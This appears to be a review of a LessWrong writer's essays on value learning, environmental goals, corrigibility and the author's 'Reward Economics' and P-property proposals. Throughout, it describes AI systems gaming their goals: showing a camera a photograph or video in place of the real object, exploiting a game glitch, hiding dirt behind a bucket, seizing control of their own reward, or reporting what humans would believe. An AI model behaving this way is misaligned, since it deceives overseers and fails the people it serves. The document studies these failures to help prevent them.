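# Q Home's LessWrong Essays on Human Values and Value Learning

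## Who Q Home is and which problems the essays address

Q Home is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Since August 2022, Q Home has posted long, informal essays on what human values consist of and how engineers could make an AI respect them. The essays belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its main ideas is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value instead of receiving a fixed list of goals. In some of the early essays, Q Home looks for a theory of values or rewards that such an AI could use. The 2025 essays have a more modest goal, which is an AI that can do limited jobs without damaging human values, even if it never learns all of them.

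Q Home describes the work as philosophical and conceptual research, and reports being familiar with many concepts from mathematics and computer science but having no mathematical or programming skills. A comment under Q Home's *Half-baked idea* (2025) contains the blunter description "almost mathematically illiterate". The 2025 essays accordingly contain no experiments or proofs. Their arguments rely on everyday examples, video games and introspection, and often stop where someone else would have to supply the formal definition.

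### The posts

On 2 February 2026, Q Home's profile listed twenty posts. Fifteen date from August 2022 to March 2023 and cover topics such as vague concepts and family resemblance, subjective experience, probability, and whether human reasoning goes against induction. Three posts from September 2022 address alignment directly, and a November 2022 essay defends a form of motivated cognition, or reasoning shaped by what one wishes were true. Q Home posted a short question about H5N1 bird flu in July 2023, then nothing for eighteen months.

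The four posts from January to April 2025 are more focused. In January Q Home asked for popular reading on environmental goals and for people to discuss them with, and got no comments. *Half-baked idea*, posted two weeks later, opens with a note that LessWrong's feedback team had found nobody knowledgeable enough to check it. In March Q Home asked a question about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Q Home (2025), *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, posted on 30 April, was the longest and most discussed piece of the year. It argues that people by default care only about things they could easily affect or understand.

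Most of the essays drew little attention. In the February 2026 list, their scores, which are totals of readers' votes, range from 0 to 37, and their comment counts range from 0 to 34. Half the posts scored 7 or less. The April 2025 essay has the highest score and the most comments, although LessWrong's own copy of it has shown 43 points. Six readers wrote 19 of its comments and Q Home wrote the other 15, so the count reflects a few long exchanges more than broad interest. By comparison, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth on a closely related problem has 133 points in the forum's own index. These figures don't show whether the ideas are right. One of the 2022 essays, which takes an estimated 41 minutes to read, drew seven points and no comments, probably because few people finished it.

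Q Home calls some of the posts from before 2024 "worse" in the profile, and attributes this to great uncertainty at the time about how events would develop.

The list shows no full post after April 2025, but Q Home revised the April essay in June 2025. The essay's page also links to comments from May and August 2025 on Q Home's Shortform, a page for notes too brief to make a post. A December 2025 survey of technical AI safety research links to the essay.

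### A strawberry on a plate

One example illustrates nearly all the problems that the 2025 essays address. Someone asks an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, which the AI sees through a camera. The AI could fetch a strawberry, or it could hold a good photograph of one in front of the lens, and the camera image would look the same either way.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, traces the problem to how a teacher would explain the word "strawberry". The teacher holds up objects and labels each one "strawberry" or "not a strawberry", but the AI receives only patterns of pixels. The teacher means that something that caused these pixels is a strawberry, while the AI may learn that the pixels themselves are a strawberry. An AI with that concept has achieved its goal once the photograph is in place. A goal about the fruit itself is an environmental goal,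 which means it concerns things in the world rather than sensor readings. Almost everything people want from a machine is an environmental goal.

Yudkowsky also describes a test for any solution. The program being tested must have a causal model of its surroundings and be able to form concepts about any level of that model, including raw sense data. It must also be able to learn and pursue a goal. The test gives the program a way to fool its own senses, and the program passes if it still pursues the real thing. If it couldn't fool its senses, fetching the fruit would not show whether its goal was the fruit or the picture of it.

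Value learning alone does not remove the difficulty. LessWrong's reference page *Value Learning* credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2011 that an AI trained only to collect reward would end up maximizing the reward itself instead of what the reward was meant to represent. He proposed giving the AI a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability. The AI updates these probabilities as it observes people, and it rates each plan by its probability-weighted average score across the pool.

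For example, the pool might contain two candidates, "the person wants a strawberry on the plate" and "the person wants the camera to show a strawberry", each with a probability of 0.5. Success counts 1 and failure 0. A real strawberry in plain view satisfies both candidates and scores 1, while the photograph satisfies only the second and scores 0.5. But if the effort of fetching fruit lowers the score by 0.6 and the photograph takes no effort, the fruit nets 0.4 and the photograph scores higher. More lessons of the same sort would not help. In every lesson the strawberry was real and the camera showed it, so the evidence fits both candidates equally well and their probabilities stay at 0.5.

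The obvious fix is to add training examples in which the two differ. The alignment researcher Abram Demski examined this fix in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He considered an AI that learns from labelled examples to build bridges, and that might instead play a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Its teachers can stage that trick and label it a failure, but they cannot stage every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning after the part that recognizes bridges has stopped.

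In Demski's account, a better design has the AI first learn a model of the world purely by prediction, without a goal. The goal is then a test applied to the model's representation of the situation instead of to the camera image. A new trick with a video should now fail for the right reason, because the model contains no physical bridge. But the AI could still learn that "bridge" means "one of the situations that people recorded and labelled as a bridge for this system's training". This wrong hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and it even fits the labellers' mistakes. No further example can rule it out, because that example would need both a positive and a negative label.

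Q Home asked in the comments there whether this was a kind of overfitting, like an AI that learned the piano in a green room and took "playing the piano" to mean playing it in a green room. The comparison is only partly fair, because a teacher can move the piano to another room, but every labelled example has a labeller. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary worlds that contain bridges but no labellers. The AI would then have to explain its model in terms people can understand, which is also a hard problem.

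### From the strawberry to the other problems

Suppose the AI does have an excellent model of the world, and the model consists of atoms and forces. Some cloud of atoms in the model corresponds to the strawberry, but nothing marks that cloud out. The pointers problem is how to specify which parts of an AI's model correspond to the things people care about. Wentworth named the problem in a 2020 essay and attributed the difficulty to the fact that human values are a function of humans' latent variables. A latent variable is something a model assumes in order to explain what it observes. Strawberries, friends and nations are latent variables in people's heads, and an AI that predicts the world perfectly may divide it up differently.

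Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses the same gap by asking the AI questions. An AI that predicts the camera image well probably has information about whether the strawberry is real, since a real strawberry will rot and a photograph will not. Researchers would like to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what the AI knows, but they can train it only on questions whose answers they can check. This could produce a direct translator, which reads the answer off the AI's internal state, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the camera feed would believe and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answer to every question in the training set. When the camera is shown a perfect photograph of a strawberry, the direct translator answers "no strawberry" and the human simulator answers "strawberry", but the researchers can't tell which reporter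 they have.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone or something optimizes it hard enough. The camera image is a good measure of strawberries for a clumsy robot that can change the image only by moving fruit. If the robot gets a printer, it can change the image without moving fruit, and the measure fails even though the camera works as before. This is why a goal that looks safe in early tests gives little assurance that it will be safe in a more capable system.

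*Half-baked idea* lists most of these problems as context, and Q Home treats them as versions of one question. If engineers had a model of the world in which "real strawberries", "pictures of strawberries" and "things sometimes correlated with strawberries" were easy to tell apart, they could point directly at the right one.

### Limited tasks and the whole of human ethics

An AI that has an exact concept of a strawberry might still strip a neighbour's garden to get one. Q Home's answer to this problem depends on two more terms.

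Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. Q Home uses the word more broadly, for a short list of prohibitions against killing everyone, seeking power, and interfering with human brains. An AI that would obey any shutdown order but causes a catastrophe before anyone can give one is corrigible in the narrow sense but not in Q Home's.

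A task-directed artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a generally capable AI that carries out limited tasks rather than pursuing a whole vision of the good. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in a wiki on alignment concepts, adds that the machine must be able to complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Put a strawberry on this plate" qualifies, but "Make the world as rich in strawberries as possible" does not, because more effort would always achieve a little more. The entry contrasts such a machine with a "Sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. It suggests that the limited machine might be easier to make safe because it can ask its user what an unclear order means, both before and during the task, and because it needs no more power than the task requires.

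Q Home's 2025 proposals are for an AI with a limited task, such as serving the strawberry. This AI has to identify the fruit, stop when the job is done and avoid causing damage along the way. It does not have to know who deserves strawberries or what makes a life go well. An AI that ran the world on humanity's behalf would need to answer such questions, and its mistakes would affect everyone. When a reader of the February post raised the difficulty of getting an AI to care about the right things, Q Home replied that the target was "the problem of environmental goals, not the problem of teaching AI morals".

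Avoiding damage still involves human values, because they determine what counts as damage. In the April discussion, Q Home suggested that one could "draw a box around human values" and tell the AI to leave the contents alone. The AI might not know which things in the box people value. The box would only need to be large enough to hold all of them and small enough to leave the AI room to be useful. The 2025 essays mainly have to show that such a box can be drawn.

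The modest aim may not be the easier one. "What this agent wants" could be a more natural concept than "strawberry", one that a learning system could pick out by its general form, and then an AI might learn a person's values more readily than the boundaries of a fruit. One commenter on the April essay, TristanTrim, said that aligning an AI with human values is the only safe way to build a superintelligence, and worried that an obedient one would let people "make stupid wishes" that harm them. Q Home answered that people could instruct a corrigible machine to protect them from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered. That covers the worst outcomes, but the people who own the machine would still choose every other wish.

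## 2022 to 2023: motivated cognition and the first alignment proposals

In *Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth*, posted on 22 November 2022, Q Home defends a "global" version of motivated cognition, in which a person combines their most important wish with what they know. Motivated cognition is usually considered a bias. Q Home calls it local wishful thinking when it ignores the facts, as when someone who wants to fly jumps off a cliff. The global version goes wrong if the person leaves out a fact or a wish, just as logic goes wrong if a relevant fact is missing.

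Q Home thinks the global version has a serious chance of being a good way to find the truth, and claims that mastering it makes anyone about twice as smart. Q Home bases this figure on an analogy with a clever person raised outside civilization who discovers a computer, not on any measurement.

The essay lists three ways the method could work without magic. It might work in our world by accident, or it might be a complicated consequence of logic and some basic facts. It might also exploit human psychology, since someone who knows what people wish for could filter their opinions and learn about the world that way. The essay has no track record of predictions to support the first explanation and no derivation to support the second. The third is the most believable, but it amounts to treating opinions as evidence and correcting for the motives behind them, which a Bayesian (someone who gives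 beliefs probabilities and updates them on evidence by Bayes' theorem) would do anyway.

### Equal intelligence

Q Home's example is the belief that most people are, in some important way, equally intelligent. Q Home wants this to be true because a world where certain people can't reach certain levels of intelligence would be "very weird and sad". The belief is partly a choice of what to study, since Q Home is interested in the core of intelligence that all people share and comes close to defining general intelligence as that core. It is also partly a claim about the world, which Q Home says could be proved wrong, for instance if some individuals had many skills of general intelligence that others lacked.

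These two parts interfere with each other. If general intelligence is whatever everybody shares, then a skill some people lack isn't part of it, and no discovery can count against the belief. Q Home doesn't address this, and admits not knowing whether the belief comes from motivated cognition or only from unusual prior probabilities.

The method isn't meant to justify every comforting belief. Q Home rejects the parallel argument for God, arguing that the evidence against God's existence is too strong, that a being beyond our world is a strange thing to believe in, and that wishes about people should come first. The last reason requires ranking wishes, but the essay gives no rule for doing so.

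### Labels and arguments

Q Home's best argument is about a step that comes before formal reasoning can start. Logic lets us infer "this is fruit" from "strawberries are fruit" and "this is a strawberry", but it doesn't supply the second premise. Bayesian reasoning has a similar gap, known as the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the risk for a smoker who runs marathons, but has few records of such people. The records of smokers give one figure and the records of runners give another, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which to use. Q Home holds that no rules exist for attaching labels to real things, and that motivated cognition is the only known idea with a chance of solving this problem, because some pairings of label and thing are more convenient than others.

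The gap is real, but a convenient label doesn't make a statement true. How the insurer groups its customers doesn't change the rate at which they die. One reader asked whether Q Home had just described instrumental rationality, which means choosing whatever serves one's goals. Q Home asked how instrumental rationality models informal argument, and added that anything that works would count as instrumental rationality in a very general sense. The reader's description seems to fit the argument about labels well, and it is much less controversial than a new theory of truth.

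The second half of the essay contains several models of how people argue, and Q Home thinks each leads back to wishes. According to one, arguments have no force of their own, so their force must come from something else, possibly motivation. Q Home illustrates this with a scene from a story by Yudkowsky. A theologian compares faith in God to trust in a lover, and an atheist answers that it's wretched to have such a relationship with an imaginary friend instead of a real lover. Logically, the answer may rest on a false choice, since a believer can have both. Q Home reads it as an appeal to put one's most important wish first, which is to love the real people nearby.

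In another model, a concept such as "intelligence" has endless versions, and people choose among them according to their interests. Q Home also proposes judging statements by how informative they are, because a false statement can still contain a lot of true information. How informative a statement is depends on the context a person cares about. These ideas describe much of how people argue, and they explain why a claim persuades or interests someone, but they don't establish whether the claim is correct.

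Consequentialism is the view that results determine whether an act is right. Q Home argues that its defenders can treat any objection as one more result to weigh, so they need far more evidence than their opponents, perhaps an infinite amount, before they begin to doubt it. The same complaint applies to a definition of general intelligence that excludes any skill some people lack.

Q Home's theory proposes a duality between motivated cognition and Bayesian reasoning, though Q Home expresses little confidence in this part. In Q Home's account, a Bayesian breaks reality into infinitely many tiny events and gives each a probability. Someone using motivated cognition starts with one large, vague event, such as "everything is going to be alright", and gives it both a probability and a complexity. They then treat the event as a function and apply it repeatedly to model all other events, with complexity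 rising and probability falling at each step. Q Home compares this to Fourier analysis, which builds complicated curves out of simple waves.

But Fourier analysis has a formula for how much of each wave to use, while the essay gives no rule for the repeated step and doesn't derive any events. Q Home told a reader, "I don't know math, so I can't check it precisely." The falling probability isn't distinctive either, because in ordinary probability theory adding detail never makes a claim more probable. So far this is an analogy, because a duality would need an exact translation between the two methods.

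### Do wishes track truth?

Much of the essay makes the weaker claim that motivated cognition is useful even if it is wrong. For example, it can help with remembering difficult theories. To recall Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness, which draws on quantum mechanics, general relativity and mathematics, Q Home imagines the best possibility for humans that today's physics allows. Q Home remembers Kant's philosophy as a list of convenient or beautiful options, such as morality being the same thing as logic, and Yudkowsky's theory of ethics as the best ethics consistent with Yudkowsky's simpler beliefs and interests, toned down by his pessimism.

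A reader objected that the best facts for humans would be something like "alignment is easy", and that nobody would get from there to Penrose's abstract theory of computability without already knowing his peculiar motives. Another reader defended the example, saying the theory's appeal is obvious because it makes consciousness special, gives the mind unity, rescues free will and sets people apart from machines. The first reader replied that if brains could compute what no ordinary computer can, physicists would describe the process with equations and the mystery would disappear. Neither reader argued that the theory's appeal makes it more likely to be true.

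A recipe that allows for each thinker's interests and pessimism can fit almost any doctrine that is already known. A fairer test would give people a philosopher's interests and ask them to pick the philosopher's real theory from a list that also includes several invented ones.

The objector also accused Q Home of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a safe claim in place of the bold one at issue. The bold claim was that wishes lead to true beliefs, and the safe one was that some people think this way and that knowing this makes them easier to predict. Q Home replied that most parts of the essay explicitly describe benefits that remain even if the method is wrong, and that the stronger claims return later. That is accurate, but the stronger claims have little support.

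Q Home says that motivated cognition makes it easy to filter false statements about science from true ones, because misconceptions are boring. The only evidence given is a comic strip about quantum computing. Q Home adds that a truly interesting misconception is worth making, which keeps counterexamples from counting against the claim. Q Home also accepts the consensus that AI alignment has no simple solution, such as writing a list of good values into the machine, and explains that Q Home wouldn't want such a solution to work. But as the objector reads the same method, it implies that alignment is easy. If the method can support both conclusions, choosing between them requires something other than wishes.

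Q Home also offers a private experience as evidence. Q Home experiences people's qualities, such as kindness, as having different versions, like colours in a spectrum, and would not expect this if motivated cognition were false. Q Home concedes that the full force of this evidence is impossible to explain to someone who doesn't share the experience. The essay closes with a "multiverse of truth", in which each statement defines its own notion of truth and any two statements are equivalent in some universe. On this view, a wish would be true in some universe, but that doesn't help anyone find out whether it is true in ours.

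Several readers couldn't tell what Q Home meant by motivated cognition. When one asked for an explanation without the term, Q Home listed uses for it, such as filling gaps in informal arguments, choosing definitions, and substituting for truth or simplicity when people can't estimate those directly. The essay makes a reasonable case for wishes as a memory aid and a source of ideas, but it does not show that they correspond to facts about the outside world. Imagining a perfect solution, for example, can help even when it is impossible.

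Wishes are better evidence of what people want. Q Home points out that people refrain from killing each other because they don't want to kill, and that they couldn't simply start wanting to. An AI learning human values would need to study such wishes.

The essay also comes close to describing Goodhart's law in human minds, without naming it. Q Home writes that bad people were once children who wanted good things, until their "wishing mechanism" broke and they began to pursue abstractions such as infinite wealth or infinite power. Money, for example, is a fair measure of a good life until someone pursues nothing else. But Q Home doesn't explain what breaks the mechanism, or why it keeps working in most people. Q Home discusses Goodhart's law directly only in the April 2025 essay.

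### Reward Economics

Two months earlier, Q Home had proposed a way to keep AIs from pursuing their goals to destructive extremes. The proposal began as a variation on the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole universe into them. Q Home imagined asking the AI instead for paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everyone would destroy that economy and so defeat the purpose.

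Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that a price can't change once trading stops, so an AI that relied on the last market price could destroy the market and keep that price forever. Q Home added the condition that the market must be active. Gwern then suggested that the AI could create programs that trade with each other. Q Home replied that no one could possibly be asking an AI to take complete control of its own reward system, and that this is a simpler and more universal lesson than the lesson that monopolies do harm.

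*Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?* (2022) expands the reply into a method. The AI models human values and the objects in the world as a "money system", a system of meaningful trades. The AI's designers specify some obviously wrong systems. The AI then tries to make paperclips that keep the value they have for humans, and it rejects any plan that breaks the system that gives them that value. Such a plan would be like killing everybody to get dollars, which would then be worthless paper.

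One dialogue in the post describes a town with an AI whose only instruction is to let people eat sweets for the rest of their lives. The AI doesn't lock people in basements with an endless supply, because sweets are only part of a day and would stop being "sweets" if people ate nothing else. It also doesn't kill everyone after giving them one sweet each, because a life is worth more than a sweet. Q Home restates the rules using the example of a one-dollar hut, where the rules are to get the hut, make sure it is worth one dollar, and not spend two dollars on it.

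Q Home applies the same reasoning to failures inspired by AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of examples. An AI told to build a house knocks down part of an existing house and restores it, so it could keep "building" forever without adding a house. A cleaning robot puts a bucket on its head to avoid seeing the dirt, and could change the room's value at will by taking the bucket off. In both cases, the AI would have to notice that no sensible economy works like that.

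The post also makes a claim about the structure of human values through another dialogue, set in a town whose only value is never to stop living things from moving. A resident squashes a bug and explains that protecting the movement of every insect and bacterium would mean restraining almost everything else that moves. Private houses also restrict movement, but only slightly, and they give people their own space to move in.

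Q Home concludes that a value can be simple while its bias towards roughly the scale at which people live is complicated. Q Home calls this scale "granularity" and compares a value to a membrane. If the granularity is too high, the value destroys itself, and if it is too low, other things swallow it. The dialogue makes this plausible, but the resident settles every hard case by explaining it, and an AI would need a way to settle such cases itself. Q Home had no formal model of granularity and asked readers to help find one.

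The AI is also meant to protect people from distortions of their own values. If the people in the first town became obsessed with sweets and neglected everything else, their AI would remember what sweets originally meant and would stop them, as long as the downsides were reasonable. But this lets the AI overrule people, which is in tension with the corrigibility Q Home hoped to get from the same approach, in which the AI would want its rewards to depend on an outside force it doesn't fully control.

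One reader pointed out that builders in a crowded city often demolish one house to build another, so a rule against this would sometimes be wrong. Q Home answered that different tasks assume different systems, and that the AI could ask a human when in doubt. The reader also noted that someone who needs nothing from a market has no reason to follow its rules. Q Home replied that the market was only a metaphor, but the point applies to a very capable AI, which might need nothing from people.

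Abram Demski, who had earlier analysed the bridge-building AI, asked why this AI wouldn't have to understand human values, since the "proper value" of something seemed to mean its value to humans. Q Home distinguished between failing at a goal, violating human values, and breaking the system one is acting on. An AI could learn about broken systems in simple games before it met any people, and would respect what it later found, much as a law-abiding traveller looks up the laws of a new country. Q Home gave a short post of 17 September 2022 a title with a similar choice in it, *Should AI learn human values, human norms or something else?*

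In the discussion with Demski, Q Home called the lessons such an AI would learn "X statements". Several of them explain why it shouldn't turn its owner into paperclips: this would destroy the reason for the task, lead to a state of no return, and break the rule in many economies that objects can't be worth more than lives. An AI could perhaps learn to avoid irreversible changes without knowing any ethics, but to learn that lives outrank objects it would have to find out what people value, which raises Demski's question again. Q Home agreed that human feedback would still have to connect X statements to ethics, but claimed that this would be easier than connecting other kinds of statement.

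Q Home also described an AI that must earn 100 points in a video game by collecting five coins that reappear after a while. It finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very quickly, and its trainers punish it. The AI concludes that it was wrong to get all its reward from one coin, so when it later discovers how to change what coins are worth, it doesn't make one coin worth 100 points. Demski thought this looked like ordinary value learning. Q Home replied that the AI's hypotheses about what is good needed special properties, and that a rule against "glitch-like" behaviour would work less well as the AI became smarter. But the AI could draw many lessons from a single punishment, including "use a slower glitch", and Q Home didn't specify what would lead it to the right one.

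Demski's main complaint was that Q Home had never said what a money system is. Putting a price on everything resembles giving everything a utility, as standard decision theory already does. Q Home answered that the idea was specific enough without a definition. Demski also worried that an AI that learned "good" from the existing world might approve of death and suffering, although he granted that an AI that didn't kill everyone would be such a big win that this problem could wait.

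He considered it more urgent to explain how the AI would come to care about things in the outside world that people can't give perfect feedback on. The Reward Economics post doesn't explain this. In any human economy, a photograph of a strawberry is worth less than a strawberry, but an AI that learns prices through a camera can show the camera a picture of the price tag as well as one of the strawberry.

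### Cars, poodles and generalization

*Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing?* (2022) appeared five days after the Reward Economics post. It is about how a network could form concepts that still work in unexpected cases, and it barely discusses values. A network that has to tell cars from poodles might learn that cars have wheels and poodles don't, but that distinction would fail for a poodle on wheels.

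In Q Home's procedure, the network broadens the feature until it fits both classes. "Wheel" becomes "anything like a circle", which also covers a poodle's round fur. The network then learns a separate version for each class, in which a car's circles stand apart and a poodle's join together. It next does the same with "being connected", and then with other features. What it has learned still applies when it is shown the poodle on wheels.

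Q Home suggests producing training pictures with DeepDream, a technique that runs an image-recognition network in reverse to make a picture look more like something the network recognizes. The network first learns to separate cars from dogs. It then generates copies of the pictures in which the cars look more like dogs and the dogs more like cars, learns to sort both the originals and the copies, and repeats the cycle with a third set.

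One reader objected that a network learns such features in parallel, more or less smoothly, rather than in sequence. The reader saw a similarity to adversarial training, which uses examples designed to mislead a network, and didn't consider the idea fundamentally bad. But the description didn't specify the mathematics, and the mathematical versions the reader could construct from it seemed false. Q Home insisted that people can discuss learning without the mathematics of neural networks, and doubted that "vagueness" was a meaningful concept.

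The reader was right that something is missing, because cars and poodles share many features and the procedure gives no reason to stretch "wheel" to "circle" instead of "thing that touches the ground". The same problem arises when choosing a version of "intelligence" or the right granularity for a value. Q Home reported no experiment, although the DeepDream version is specific enough for a programmer to test.

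## February to April 2025: what people are able to care about

*Half-baked idea*, posted on 4 February 2025, starts with an AI watching a room full of animals through a camera. As in the strawberry problem, the AI should care about the animals and not their images, but here the objects move. Movement helps because it gives the animals on the screen features that an AI can detect without knowing what an animal is. They move continuously instead of jumping from place to place, keep to certain relative speeds, and have certain sizes. Q Home calls such features P properties. A P-variable is any variable with these properties in the AI's model of the world, such as the position of a cat.

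Q Home assumes that the AI models the world as objects interacting in space and time, and admits not knowing how much depends on this. The AI could then look for the best world-model that contains objects with P properties. Ideally it would find clouds of atoms that move the way the animals on the screen do. But it might instead find a model of the camera's screen, since patches of pixels move continuously too. So Q Home has the AI look for the model with the most P-variables. A model of the screen would have fewer, because it leaves out the many things with P properties that never appear on camera.

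Suppose the camera shows three cats and two more are asleep behind the sofa. A model of the screen has three P-variables, the three cat images. A model of the room has the five cats and also the three images, because the screen is part of the world. Q Home argues from this that real things always outnumber their images. But the room model still contains the images, and counting variables doesn't make the AI care about the cats instead. Q Home answers that the difference between cats and images would be easy to define in such a model, so someone could pick out the cats directly.

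Counting P-variables also requires a limit on complexity, because otherwise the AI could add invisible cats to any model. Q Home wants the AI to leave out useless P-variables and to measure something like density, meaning how many contribute to a particular situation, rather than the total. Neither the limit nor the density has a formula yet. A cat could count as one object or as a head, a trunk, a tail and four legs, since each part also moves continuously, and a rule that rewards higher counts would favour counting the parts separately.

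Q Home expects a good search to produce a model containing objects people care about, though it might not. The reason is that, by default, people care only about objects they can meaningfully interact with in daily life, through ordinary activities such as walking, moving things, staying in one place and looking around. People can change their distance from the bed by walking towards it, and how much they see by closing their eyes. They probably can't control the distance between two particular oxygen molecules without doing something very strange. If people can handle an object in everyday ways, it must behave roughly as it appears to, so the real cat should share the P properties of its image.

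### A video game made of balls

Q Home illustrates the method with a first-person video game whose landscape and objects are all made of coloured balls the size of tennis balls. A force holds the balls together, the physics is Newtonian, and a sun emits particles of light that bounce off surfaces. The player wants to push boxes to a certain place. As the player moves, the game feeds the player's coordinates into a pseudorandom number generator, a formula whose output looks random, and uses the results to swap arbitrary balls.

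An AI could describe this game at five levels: the image on the screen, structures made of balls, individual balls, waves of light, and individual light particles. Q Home thinks the AI should be able to work out that it needs to care about the structures. The player can control a box by pushing it, but can't easily control a single ball, which may jump across the map when the player takes a step. A box is still a box in the same place after one of its balls is replaced with another. Light is harder to interact with because of its speed and nature.

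This explains why the AI should prefer boxes to balls and light, but not why it should prefer boxes to the screen. The player can easily control the image on the screen too, by pushing a box or turning around. Q Home needs the density rule again, since the game contains boxes that the player isn't looking at.

### What readers of the February post objected to

One commenter recommended *Model-based Utility Functions*, a paper proposing agents that first infer a model of their environment and then compute utility from it. According to its abstract, the designers must supply specifications that the agent matches to structures in the learned model. Q Home asked whether the paper ignored the main problem by assuming that algorithms for this matching already existed. The question was fair, and P properties are an attempt to supply the missing matching step.

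The same commenter pointed out that people sometimes want things to move at close to the speed of light, and asked whether a data packet counts as an object. Q Home said it might, but that the properties only need to describe actions people can easily perceive and comprehend. They are for finding the objects people are likely to care about and don't limit how fast anyone can act. The commenter still worried that letting an AI decide when to bypass the properties would bring back the ordinary alignment problem. Q Home agreed that this would matter if the properties were used to limit an AI's side effects, but not if they were only used to identify objects.

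Another commenter thought the method left too much work to the people who specify the properties, and wanted more of the selection to come from the environment. Q Home replied that the target was environmental goals, not morality. That reduces the work, but people still have to write the properties and then choose the right object from the model.

This commenter also warned that the AI might assign the properties to atoms, quantum fields or a person's individual cells, joking that what atoms "want" is to obey the laws of physics. Q Home answered that the method doesn't model desires or beliefs. This answers the joke, but cells remain a problem. A blood cell moves continuously and fairly slowly, and a room with one person in it contains trillions of cells, so a search for the most P-variables could easily select them. The size property might exclude cells if specified well, but it would not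 exclude arms and legs.

The commenter's last complaint was that demonstrations in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, often let researchers cheat on these problems without noticing. The ball game has a similar weakness, because Q Home wrote the list of levels that the AI is supposed to discover.

### The April principle

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home generalized the argument about daily life, claiming that by default people care only about variables they could in principle easily optimize or comprehend. Optimizing a variable means pushing it towards a preferred value, as someone does with the distance to the bed.

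"Could" makes the claim broader than it may seem. Q Home writes that cave people could easily optimize the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, although they had never heard of quantum waves. People could also comprehend the usual behaviour of a red-lipped batfish even if they never looked at one. The "or" matters too, because people can understand and care about things they can't change, such as how their grandparents met.

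Q Home's justification is partly historical. People in the past couldn't have valued anything that was too hard for them to optimize or comprehend. New values then grow out of older, simpler ones. Q Home cares about subtle pleasures because they resemble simple ones, and about complex notions of fairness because they resemble simpler notions. Similarly, the concept of a real strawberry resembles the concept of sensory information about strawberries. Prehistoric people already had friendship, love and adventure, and Q Home thinks huge advances in knowledge haven't changed human values very much since then.

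The principle therefore has an exception for things that are hard to grasp but connected to something simpler. The exception is reasonable, but almost anything resembles something simpler in some respect, and Q Home doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be. If someone claimed to care about quantum entanglement, a defender of the principle could either doubt the claim or attribute it to a simpler value, such as curiosity.

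Q Home grants that the principle would be false for some possible value systems, but argues that it is a priori true for humans, so people can know it without investigating the world. In Q Home's view, introspection shows the progression from simple values to complicated ones. This seems too confident, because introspection can show someone that two of their values are similar, but not which of them produced the other. A claim about what prehistoric people valued also needs evidence about those people.

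### From V1 to Vn

In April, Q Home turned the February post's yes-or-no test into a ranking of variables, from V1, the easiest to optimize or comprehend, to Vn, the hardest that people can still manage. The ranking uses a few simple properties like those from February. For a green ball in someone's field of view, these are continuous movement, smooth movement without abrupt turns, low speed, and few distinct parts. The better a variable's behaviour fits these properties, the earlier it ranks.

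To rank variables by how easy they are to optimize, Q Home first ranks actions from simple to complicated. A variable is easy to optimize if changes in a simple action correlate with changes in the variable. Q Home calls this definition incomplete. Correlation is not enough, because opening an umbrella is a simple action that correlates well with rain but doesn't cause it.

Q Home applies the ranking to five things connected with a diamond. People are most likely to care about images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms we call diamonds, because these are the easiest to see and handle. They are less likely to care about individual atoms in a diamond, which are too small to interact with easily. Photons bouncing off the diamond rank lower still because they are so fast, although their behaviour is otherwise fairly easy to understand. Quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and those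 of other objects rank last, because their logic is too unlike that of everyday things.

The order is plausible, but something can rank high on one property and low on another. Q Home's appendix compares a train with a dog. The train is harder to deal with because it is bigger and faster, but easier to predict because it runs on a track and has no brain. To put the two on one scale, someone has to decide how much speed counts against predictability. Q Home acknowledges that this requires arbitrary choices and loses information, but expects the loss to be small because human comprehension doesn't feel very high-dimensional from the inside. That feeling is weak evidence, since people may not notice most of what their comprehension depends on.

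The ranking is also less informative about feelings than about diamonds. Q Home places hunger before anger because simple actions can switch hunger on and off, and anger before love because anger is easier to trigger. But even if love comes after anger, an AI that knew this would still not know what love is. For diamonds, the properties at least describe something an AI could search for.

In February, that search was for a single model with the most P-variables. In the April version, the AI first builds a world-model from V1 variables alone, then one from V2 variables that predicts more, then one from V3 variables, and so on. An early model might contain only glittering shapes that come and go, while a later one contains solid diamonds that stay in the drawer when nobody is looking. Q Home treats whatever lies beyond Vn as noise. The AI has to predict this noise because it might add up to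 a catastrophe, but people don't care about its inner structure.

### Finding the lives in a game's memory

Q Home compares the search for human values to a way of hacking video games. A player who wants infinite lives uses a memory scanner, a program that lists the numbers a game has stored, and keeps only those that change as the player's number of lives changes.

| Stored value | Start | Lose a life | Lose a life | Gain a life | Wait | Result |
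|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lives | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | stays |
| Displayed lives | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | stays |
| Seconds left | 300 | 270 | 240 | 210 | 200 | out when a life is gained |
| Score | 0 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 400 | out at the first loss |
| Level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | out at the first loss |
| Random number | 88 | 61 | 17 | 52 | 9 | out at the wait |

The random number happens to fall twice and rise once, but it changes while the player waits, so the player rules it out too. The player never has to know what any of the values mean. Q Home hopes that simple rules about how variables change could pick out the variables people care about in the same way.

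But Q Home notes that two values often remain. One controls how many lives the player has, and the other controls the number on the screen. They correspond to the strawberry and its picture. More filtering of the same kind won't separate them because they change together.

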